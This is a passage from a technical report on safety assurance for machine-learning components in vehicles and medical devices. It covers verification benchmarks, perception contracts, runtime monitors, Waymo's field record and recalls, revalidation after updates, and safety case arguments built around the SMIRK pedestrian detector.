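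| Photos, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than network size. The tool decided every problem for the largest network, but some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison but contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the people who proposed those problems had also removed the images for which a basic method could prove the property. The rates therefore depend heavily on who chose the problems, and a developer cannot learn from them what share of a product's behaviour is provable.

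The benchmark closest to SMIRK is an object detector, and the winner proved 66 of its 72 properties. A property holds if at least one box still identifies the object after small changes to the image. But this detector is a much reduced version of a common design and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas SMIRK's are 752 pixels wide.

Finding failures is much easier than ruling them out. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

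Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though the results are still modest. One such network, which sorts small photos into ten classes, labelled 84% of test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 66% of the test images were labelled correctly and would keep the same label if pixel values changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were only 57% and 35%.

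### From a proved property to a safe system

A proved property may be only part of what safety requires. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice that ACAS Xu gives. They did not prove whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other, which they left for later work.

The inputs that matter may also lie outside the proved region. One benchmark concerns a camera that moves by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 70 km/h covers that distance in about half a microsecond, so a proof of this kind gives almost no assurance about the next image the car will take. A region can also be too large. For the chatbot filters, the region is a box drawn around rephrased versions of a question, each converted into a list of 30 numbers. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may never occur in use.

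Rounding is another reason a proof may not hold for the deployed network, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows. Most tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but networks usually run on rounded numbers. In the common 32-bit format, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1.

Murray measured how much rounding errors matter, using a formally verified program that certifies robustness under exact arithmetic. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the sizes developers normally use. Murray then altered a network that reads handwritten digits, adding a million to every neuron in one layer and cancelling the effect in the next, which left rounding errors behind. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified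 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those Murray found a nearby image that got a different label. A similar change to a network for colour photos produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9%.

Rounding seems to be a minor concern for ordinary networks but a serious one if a supplier could have tampered with the weights. Murray's method accounts for rounding by calculating how far it can shift the scores and requiring a correspondingly larger lead.

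Finally, the tool may be wrong. Eight of the thirteen competitors gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes missing counterexamples. An unfinished tool gave 955 incorrect answers, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The tool in fourth place gave 94, and the winner gave one.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a valid counterexample, the proof counts as correct. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be better at this task, but the benchmark's proposers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose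 unsound tools.

"Proved" does not mean the same thing for every competitor. SobolBox samples and optimises the network's outputs, and can report that a property holds if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is not sound. A certifier therefore has to know how a tool reached its verdict. Finding this out is one purpose of tool qualification, the process for establishing that a tool is fit for its role. The competition's organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

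### Perception contracts

Proofs about small changes to pixels are of limited use for showing that a car will stop in time. Another approach is to assume a limit on the errors of the perception system, prove the controller safe under that assumption, and test the assumption separately. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use such an assumption, called a perception contract. For each true state of the car, it lists the outputs that the perception system may produce. The contract must meet two conditions:

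- **Conformance:** the real perception system's output is always on the list, in all the weather and lighting conditions covered.
- **Correctness:** the controller keeps the car safe whichever output on the list it receives.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the contract allows the reported distance to be wrong by up to 2 metres, the controller must start braking by the time the reported distance is 27 metres. The true distance is then at least 25 metres so, ignoring delays, the car stops in time for every permitted error.

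This part is ordinary mathematics. The neural network matters only for conformance, which developers check on data because nobody has an exact model of how fog or glare affects a camera image. As with the emergency brake, 299 independent encounters without a breach would support a limit of 1%, so the overall safety claim is still statistical. But the contract gives testers a limit derived from the braking distance, unlike SMIRK's borrowed 93%.

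Researchers have used perception contracts to verify lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. Miao and colleagues use a contract while the car is driving. Their system works out which true states could have produced each camera reading, then acts on the most dangerous one. They tried it on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. It kept the car safe in 33, while adding only 2.8% to the average completion time. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the contract, which they had learned from data, did not fully conform to the perception system. They had not proved that it did.

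### Proofs written by AI and checked by computer

Writing a formal proof by hand is slow, but AI can now write much of it. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the proofs behind the rounding method, and wrote them for Rocq, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) lists making things up as the weakness of AI agents. The checker rejects invented steps in a formal proof, so the proof's validity does not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote it.

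People must still judge whether the theorem is the one they need. If someone had reversed the limit on an aircraft's heading error in the NASA example, a checker would still accept a valid proof of the resulting theorem, but that proof would not make the aircraft any safer. Tan likewise notes that approval of a formal version of a requirement is recorded, but does not prove that the version matches the original requirement.

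Murray therefore audited the definitions, the main theorem statements and the axioms (statements the checker accepts without proof). This is far less work than reading every step of the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the notation and the engineering. The audit matters even more if AI also drafts the definitions, because a small change to a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one that no longer covers the real system. A reviewer who did not take part in the drafting seems the best safeguard.

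The proof must also apply to the program that people run. Murray's theorems cover the method, but the experiments used a separate Python version, also written with AI, which nobody has formally verified. Confidence in that version has to come from other checks.

The tool vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. It decided 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and none of its answers were marked incorrect. This is a strong test result, but no independent checker has confirmed its 1,947 proofs, so a certifier who relies on one of them is relying on the tool's record.

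## Collecting evidence in use and renewing it after a change

Before release, developers can only estimate what a system will encounter and how people will use it. Records from actual use let them check those estimates. But the records apply to particular versions under particular conditions, so developers have to renew part of the evidence whenever they change the system or use it somewhere new.

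### What operation adds

In May 2026, Waymo recalled its driverless taxis because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Developers could have included floods in their test scenarios, but no list of scenarios covers everything that happens on real roads.

Operation also yields useful numbers of rare events. A situation that arises once in ten million miles will probably not occur in a 100,000-mile road test, but a fleet that drives 271 million miles should encounter it about 27 times.

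Finally, operating records can correct the assumptions behind a requirement. The limit derived earlier for an emergency brake allowed it to fail in 1% of the cases in which the driver does not react, on the assumption that a collision becomes imminent once every 10,000 hours. If records show that collisions become imminent once every 2,000 hours, the limit falls to 0.2%. The developers then need 1,497 encounters without a failure, instead of the 299 that supported the old limit.

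### Runtime monitors and trusted fallbacks

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the learned component's outputs or the state of the vehicle while the system is in use. If a check fails, a switch hands control from the learned component to a simpler fallback. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. For instance, a neural network might steer an aircraft along a taxiway while a monitor measures the distance to the centre line. If the aircraft strays too far, conventional code stops it.

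Developers can verify the fallback and the switch with the methods used for conventional software, so less depends on the network. But the switch must happen early enough. The car in the perception contract example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor and the switch together take half a second, the car covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must detect the problem at least 35 metres before the obstacle.

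Monitors work best when they check simple conditions. Engineers can use Ogma and Copilot, two of the tools that Agogino and colleagues cover, to turn a requirement written in FRET into monitoring code. This works for a limit on speed or position, but not for "there is a pedestrian in this image", because the monitor would have to recognise pedestrians itself.

The monitor needs evidence of its own, starting with its miss rate. If it misses a share m of the system's failures, and the fallback fails in a share f of the cases it takes over, then

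rate of dangerous failures = system's failure rate × (m + (1 − m) × f)

Suppose the system fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 10% of failures and the fallback fails 1% of the time. Dangerous failures then occur about once in 9,200 hours. A perfect fallback would only extend this interval to 10,000 hours, so the developers should work on the monitor. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 10% of failures, they need it to catch 29 out of 29 independent failures, real or deliberately introduced. These failures must cover the conditions that cause the system to fail, since fog that hides a pedestrian from the network also hides the pedestrian from a monitor using the same camera.

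Even a low false alarm rate can trigger a monitor's fallback often. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a rate of 0.1% per check would trigger the fallback 36 times an hour. False alarms can also be dangerous. When SMIRK's anomaly detector raises an alarm, the fallback is not to brake, so a false alarm can leave a pedestrian unprotected.

A monitor's log should include the time, the software version, the sensor readings and the outcome of each switch to the fallback. Developers can use it to estimate how often the system leaves its operating domain and how often the fallback works, but not how many failures the monitor missed. A year without alarms may therefore mean that the system is safe or that the monitor isn't detecting failures. To tell the difference, developers can compare the log with accident reports and have people review a random sample of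 hours without alarms.

### The record of driverless taxis

The strongest field evidence for a learned system in a safety-critical role comes from Waymo's taxis. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the main outside study, is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

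| Source | Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo | Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Injury | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |

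The crash counts in the Waymo rows were calculated from the differences and percentages the company published. Their intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human crash rate as known, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in that rate.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths.

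Teoh and two colleagues went beyond the company's analysis by reading the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They did this because operators had to report even trivial contacts until NHTSA raised the threshold in June 2025, while people often fail to report real crashes to the police. They decided that 22% of the crashes were reportable or might be. This judgement is subjective, but they counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars. Seven of Waymo's 64 crashes had unknown injuries, and counting all seven as injury crashes would still leave Waymo's injury rate 72% below the human rate.

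The study is not fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo and the crash descriptions come from the operators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) suggests how misleading such descriptions can be. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the operators' text, then checked the results against a separate record of the contact points. The contact points indicated that the driverless car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Using the contact points, Jang still found that driverless cars were much less likely than human-driven cars to be the striking vehicle in serious rear-end crashes. Their ratio of striking to being struck was 0.12, compared with 1 for human-driven cars.

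### Criticisms of the human baseline

Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of these crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

The choice of area matters more, at least in San Francisco. Waymo's baseline there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the adjustment, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two baselines are almost the same once the adjustment is removed. The San Francisco baselines probably differ because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo's method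 seems fairer, since dense districts have more crashes, but the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on it. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be 47% below the lower baseline.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unacceptable standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a system safe. The average is the right baseline for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace typical driving, but an attentive, sober driver is a better comparison for deciding whether a developer has removed avoidable risks. Nobody has good figures for how many miles attentive, sober people drive.

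The human average also includes old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study that compares Waymo with drivers of recent cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, reductions only slightly smaller than those relative to all drivers. Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so this evidence is not independent either.

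Empty taxis also make injury rates harder to compare. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers, and that empty cars explained about 42% of this gap. However, empty cars cannot explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Airbags also deploy in empty cars, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

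These results do not transfer to other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, a service that has since closed, but could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors still do not share their mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that a count of incidents alone does not separate the system's behaviour from how much and where people use it.

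### Incidents that crash rates leave out

A driverless car can behave dangerously without hitting anything. Some of Waymo's taxis stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. Waymo reported no collisions, so the problem would not appear in a crash rate.

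Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents that November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. The problem therefore persisted, but the fix may still have made incidents less frequent, because the period after it was about four times as long as the period before it. To measure the effect, investigators would need to know how many school buses the taxis met in each period.

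Incident records are best for showing that something can go wrong. One confirmed incident can disprove a claim that a car always stops for school buses. Estimating how often it fails to stop requires a count of the times it should have stopped, consistent reporting and the software version involved.

A good operating record can fail to cover a new condition. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not establish how its cars would behave on freeways, which both sets of crash statistics exclude. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones, which the state called an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had already issued a recall over freeway construction zones. It later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles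 for entering closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### What a change invalidates

When engineers change a line of conventional code, they can trace which requirements and tests the change affects. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so developers cannot assume that any part of its behaviour stays the same.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can carry over |
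|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Error rates, proofs about the network, the monitor's miss and false alarm rates | Hazard analysis, requirements, labelled test images, proofs about unchanged code |
| New data about actual use | The claim that the old test sample was representative | Results for each condition tested |
| New operating condition | Hazard analysis, requirements and data coverage for that condition; any overall failure rate | Results for the old conditions, reported separately |
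| New camera | Tests on images from the old camera, simulator checks | Hazard analysis, if the camera's role is the same |

New data can weaken a safety argument even if the product has not changed. If developers use the data for retraining, they have to check it for overlap with the test images. A perception contract can save some work after retraining because the proof that the controller is safe within the permitted error limits still holds. The developers only need to test again whether the new network stays within those limits.

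Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on language models that another company may update without notice. The application's developer then needs a fixed version of the model or an automatic check for changes, because otherwise nobody knows when the old results no longer apply.

A practical procedure for deciding what to repeat is:

1. Compare the new version with the assured one and list every difference in weights, code, hardware, data and intended conditions.
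2. Check whether the claim itself has changed, for example because the system has a new use, a wider operating domain or a looser limit. If so, go back to the hazard analysis and treat certification as starting again for the affected claims.
3. If the claim is the same, list what each existing result depends on. Keep a result only if none of those things changed.
4. For a retrained network, rerun all tests and proofs that involve it, including the monitor's tests and every past incident that developers can reproduce. Use new images for the final failure rate.
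5. Run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare them group by group, with limits fixed beforehand.
6. If the new version passes and the certifier's rules allow it, release it to a small part of the fleet first and keep the old version ready.

Step 4 includes regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken anything that used to work. Old test cases are good enough for this.

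Narrowing the operating domain is often the fastest response to a problem. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it developed a fix for flooded roads. Narrowing the domain requires less new evidence than extending it, but the developers must still show that the car obeys the new restriction. They should also recalculate the failure rate for the remaining conditions, because it can be higher than the old average if the excluded conditions were easy.

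### An update that improves the average

Suppose developers retrain a pedestrian detector and compare the old and new versions on the same 10,000 independent images, each of a different pedestrian. The requirement allows the detector to miss at most 7% of pedestrians in each group. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Images | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
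| Other adults | 9,000 | 450 (5.0%) | 270 (3.0%) |
| Children | 800 | 40 (5.0%) | 24 (3.0%) |
| Road workers | 200 | 6 (3.0%) | 24 (12.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 496 (5.0%) | 318 (3.2%) |

The new version misses 178 fewer people overall but four times as many road workers. The old version met the limit for road workers, with an upper bound of 5.8%, but the new one clearly does not.

Running both versions on the same images also shows whether the decline could be due to chance. Suppose both miss the same four road workers, the old version misses two that the new one finds, and the new version misses 20 that the old one finds. If the versions were equally good, each of these 22 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either version. The probability that at least 20 would favor the old one is about 6 in 100,000.

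With only 20 road workers in the test, the developers might not have noticed. A detector that misses 12% of road workers has a 29% chance of missing at most one of the 20.

The requirement rules out releasing the new version, even though it protects more people, because it would shift risk onto people who work on the road. The developers can keep the old version while they add road workers to the training data, then test the next version on new images. Relaxing the limit instead would change the claim, so the certifier would have to decide.

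### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, for which Congress created a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled software two years later. The plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. They must keep the device within its intended use.
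- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the criteria that the new version must meet.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks.

If a change follows the authorised plan and passes the tests, the maker records the results and releases the change without a new application. If the change fails the tests, the maker must not release it under the plan.

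For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to support new scanners. The protocol could require 300 new scans of stroke patients from each scanner and allow at most 21 misses, which keeps the upper bound on the miss rate below 10%. It could also forbid a drop of more than two percentage points in the detection rate for any existing scanner or age group. Using the program to look for tumours would be a new intended use and would need a separate application.

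In an early case, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with such a plan in February 2020. Only a small minority of authorised AI-enabled devices have one so far.

The FDA reviews the protocol but not the result of every update, so vague criteria would leave the maker to judge its own work. If each version is compared only with the previous one and its detection rate may be two points lower, five updates could lower the rate by ten points. The protocol should therefore require each new version to be compared with the one the FDA originally authorised as well as with its immediate predecessor.

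## Assembling the evidence into an argument and judging it

Before requirements, data, test results, proofs and operating records can justify a decision, somebody has to link them and explain why each one supports its claim. A reviewer then has to look for weak points in the argument.

### Tracing one hazard through SMIRK

Engineers record the links in a traceability table. The table below follows the hazard that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, starting from requirements that Borg and colleagues set to control it, and uses their codes.

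| Requirement | Data it calls for | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m (SYS-PER-REQ2) | Every type of pedestrian in the operating domain (DAT-COM-REQ2) | Count misses in the 92,592 verification images within 50 m | 2,927 misses, or 3.2% |
| Perform as required in all situations in the operating domain (SYS-ROB-REQ1) | Partial views of pedestrians crossing the road (DAT-COM-REQ6) | Count misses among pedestrians at the edge of the image | 226 misses in 1,031 images, or 22% |
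| Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios (SYS-ML-REQ1) | Examples of the effects of known system failures (DAT-COM-REQ7) | **Missing** | **Missing** |

The first row is complete, and a reviewer can use it to settle a discrepancy between two published tables, one of which gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres and the other 2,927. SMIRK missed 2,972 pedestrians in total up to 80 metres, and 45 of them were between 50 and 80 metres, so 2,927 is right. Somebody probably copied the total into the wrong row.

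The test in the second row exists, but the team labelled it DAT-COM-REQ4, the code for camera angles, so a search for the partial-view code would not find it. The team's table of links also does not connect partial views to the 7% limit, although partly visible pedestrians are the ones SMIRK misses most often.

The third row has a gap. The team required images that show the effects of system failures, such as a camera that has slipped out of position, but reports no check that the data contain any. A reviewer should ask for the images or for a reason to drop the requirement.

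Another requirement, that the data contain both positive and negative examples, does not appear in the team's table. The team says it included the requirement mainly to match earlier work and pre-empt questions from safety assessors. The requirement clearly matters for ghost braking, so the link would be easy to add.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A traceability table shows that a result exists, but it takes an argument to show why the result is good enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, define an argument as the link between evidence and a claim, including the rule that justifies the step. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption.

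The claim in the first row of the table is that SMIRK misses at most 7% of nearby pedestrians in its operating domain. The evidence is the count of 2,927 misses. The argument is that the test rate carries over to the whole domain, which holds only if the test images resemble what the camera will see there. Bloomfield and colleagues call such a condition a side claim. They often leave side claims out of their templates to save space, but say that a real case must state them.

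They allow five kinds of step in an argument:

- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as adults, children and road workers.
- **Substitution** replaces one object with an equivalent one, such as a real car with a simulated one.
- **Concretion** makes a vague term precise, for example by turning "rarely misses pedestrians" into a 7% limit.
- **Calculation or proof** derives a value from others.
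- **Evidence incorporation** connects the lowest claim to a result.

Restricting the kinds of steps helps reviewers because each kind has a typical weakness. They should check whether the two objects in a substitution are equivalent, and whether a decomposition leaves out a part, as the example above leaves out wheelchair users.

SMIRK's safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing the same structure. In GSN, a claim is a goal, an argument is a strategy and a piece of evidence is a solution. Context, assumptions and justifications have separate symbols.

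### The six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues based their argument on the AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, which divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages. For each stage, the guidance supplies an argument pattern, a template that developers complete with the details of their own system.

| Stage | What SMIRK's developers produced |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component; scoping argument |
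| 2. Requirements | Detailed safety requirements; results of validating them; requirements argument |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and a report justifying them; development, internal test and verification data; log of how the team generated the data; validation results; data argument |
| 4. Learning | Development log; the trained model; internal test results; learning argument |
| 5. Verification | Verification log; verification results; verification argument |
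| 6. Deployment | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results; deployment argument |

These are 23 of the 34 artefacts in SMIRK's safety case. The others are the six blank patterns and five inputs, such as the system description and the test scenarios.

The process is meant to loop back to earlier stages. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) mention a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Use in clinics revealed a hazard the designers had not foreseen, which was that the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The developers therefore returned to the hazard analysis behind the first stage.

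The 2025 version has 36 artefacts, and the changes are in the last stage. Developers now record and check their assumptions about the hardware and software the model will run on. For example, fitting a network onto a car's computer may mean storing its weights less precisely, so the developers have to repeat the tests on that computer.

### One branch of SMIRK's argument

The branch from the top claim down to the 3.2% miss rate runs as follows, in simplified wording:

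1. **Claim:** the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements in the operating domain. **Assumption:** these are the right requirements.
2. **Claim:** the model meets them as developed. **Argument:** the team turned them into one requirement on missed pedestrians and one on ghost braking, and shows that the model meets both.
3. **Claim:** the model meets the requirement on missed pedestrians. **Argument:** it meets the performance and robustness requirements derived from it.
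4. **Claim:** the model meets the performance requirements. **Argument:** tests can show this, and formal methods are not mature enough for a network this complex. Four claims support the step:
   - The testers were independent of the developers. **Evidence:** verification log.
   - The test results meet the requirements. **Evidence:** verification results, including the 3.2%.
   - The verification data are sufficient. **Evidence:** verification log.
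   - The test platform represents the platform on which the system will run. **Evidence:** verification log.

The second of these four claims has the best support, apart from the disputed limit on consecutive misses, and the last has almost none. The published log records who ran the tests, which groups of images they examined and when a predicted box counts as correct, but it does not cover the platform. This omission hardly matters for SMIRK, which runs only in the simulator that produced the images. For a real car, the last claim would be one of the hardest to support.

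The assumption in the first step also limits the conclusion. Hawkins and colleagues say developers should justify it in full in the safety case for the whole system. A hazard workshop supports the assumption for SMIRK, but there is no whole-system safety case. The argument therefore supports a conclusion only about the recognition component, which is less than the title *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* suggests.

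The team completes each AMLAS pattern mainly by listing the artefacts that belong to it. Readers can find every artefact, which is rare and valuable, but they often have to work out for themselves why one is sufficient.

### Process records

The verification log is largely a process record, because it describes how the team worked. SMIRK's safety case shows that such records are useful but easily leave gaps.

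The two Fagan inspections are evidence for the requirements and the data specification. All the reviewers worked in automotive research and development, but they came from the organisations that wrote the paper. An outside reviewer would have made the evidence stronger.

**Version control.** The team kept the code and documents in a public repository that records every change separately, so a reader can see what changed after an inspection. For a product, the records must also link each test result to the exact weights, data and software libraries used, because otherwise the result may belong to a different version.

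**Independence of testers.** Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives at Level A of DO-178C, 33 of which require an independent checker. At Level D, only 5 of 26 do. For SMIRK, the company Semcon led the development of the model with support from the research institute RISE, and engineers from another company, Infotiv, led the model's tests. The judgment that the complete system had passed two of its requirements-based tests was not independent, because it was made by the paper's first three authors, who belong to RISE and Semcon.

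**Qualification of tools.** If a tool replaces a manual check and nobody verifies its output, a fault in the tool can go straight into the evidence. Aviation therefore requires developers to qualify such tools under the DO-330 standard. Tan explains that the effort this takes depends on how much harm the tool could do and on the level of the software it supports, and warns that a tool's answer can be the same every time and still be wrong. The SMIRK team used a tool to choose its 25 test scenarios, and some pairs were missing from them. Either the tool or the way the team used it was at fault, and a short independent check would have caught the error.

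**Competence of staff.** Borg and colleagues say that only a sensor expert can judge whether the simulator's radar signatures are realistic, and that newcomers struggled with what counts as a false positive. A training certificate is weak evidence that someone understands these things. For people who label images, Paterson and colleagues suggest training them and then checking a random sample of their labels, which provides better evidence.

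SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this threatens the validity of their work. A commercial developer could not do the same, because reviewers need names to check competence and independence, and EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system.

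### Does a good process show that a product is safe?

The standards for conventional software rely heavily on process. This is most justified where failures must be too rare for testing to measure, because a disciplined process can remove faults that no practical test would find. Critics object that completing the required activities is weak evidence about the particular product. Rushby makes the related point that if the 71 objectives at Level A make a compelling case, the 26 at Level D must make a weaker one, and certifiers need a way to measure how much weaker.

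The main alternative to standards, described in a report by the research institute SRI, is the assurance case (a safety case that may also cover other properties, such as security). Standards essentially specify only the evidence that developers must produce, while an assurance case adds an explicit argument. In principle, this lets developers adapt the evidence to the system and adopt new techniques sooner. But reviewers have to judge a new argument each time instead of checking the evidence against a familiar list.

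Process evidence seems weaker for learned components than for conventional code. Paterson and colleagues note that training is partly random, so each run produces a different model. The same careful process can therefore produce one network that recognises road workers and another that does not, and only testing the finished networks will reveal the difference.

Other evidence still depends on process records. The 3.2% miss rate would mean little if the developers had trained the model on the verification images, and only records of who used which data can rule that out. Inspections can also improve the product directly, as SMIRK's did, although the published paper still contains conflicting limits on consecutive misses.

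### Tests and documents written by AI

AI can now write many of the tests and reports in a safety case. Tan used AI to write a program that defines the geometry of a wing spar, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Such checks work equally well whoever wrote the program, but passing them does not show that they were the right checks.

The conflicting limits in SMIRK's documents show how this could go wrong. Suppose an AI system writes the test for consecutive misses using the 3% limit from the results table. SMIRK's result of 2.3% passes, and the AI-written report correctly records a pass. A second AI system checks the report against the same table and agrees. A reviewer who checks the specification finds that the limit is 1% and that SMIRK fails the requirement.

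Agreement between AI systems is weak evidence because they often make the same mistakes. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that the errors of more than 350 language models were substantially correlated, even across providers, and Goel and colleagues (2025), who observed that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Human approval can also mislead, because both experts and novices tend to trust automated advice too much. In one experiment Tan describes, explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

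Reviewers of AI-written material should check in particular that:

- each expected result comes from the requirement and not from running the program under test;
- the test fails when somebody deliberately puts a fault into the program;
- no test is switched off or so loose that it cannot fail;
- every number and reference in a report matches the original log or document;
- the record names the AI model, its inputs and the person who approved the result.

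The second check is the most informative because it does not depend on how convincing the test looks. For SMIRK, a tester could delete every tenth detection from the output and see whether the test for missed pedestrians detects the change.

### How a reviewer tests a claim

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. For example, SMIRK's 22% miss rate for partly visible pedestrians counts against the claim that it performs as required in all situations. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim has enough support. For example, simulated pedestrians may be easier to recognise than real ones, in which case the test results are correct but are weak evidence of performance on real roads.

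*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal by Bloomfield and Rushby, recommends keeping defeaters in the safety case together with the answers to them. Later reviewers can then see which doubts somebody has already examined. A reviewer could work through each claim in this order:

1. Write down the claim with its conditions and the software version. Open the evidence itself and recount at least one figure.
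2. List the defeaters. One way to find them is to argue for the opposite conclusion.
3. Ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false.
4. Check whether the people were independent, and whether separate pieces of evidence share a source.
5. Trace each assumption to a person or document that justifies it.
6. Answer each defeater with evidence, narrow the claim, or record the remaining doubt and who accepted it.

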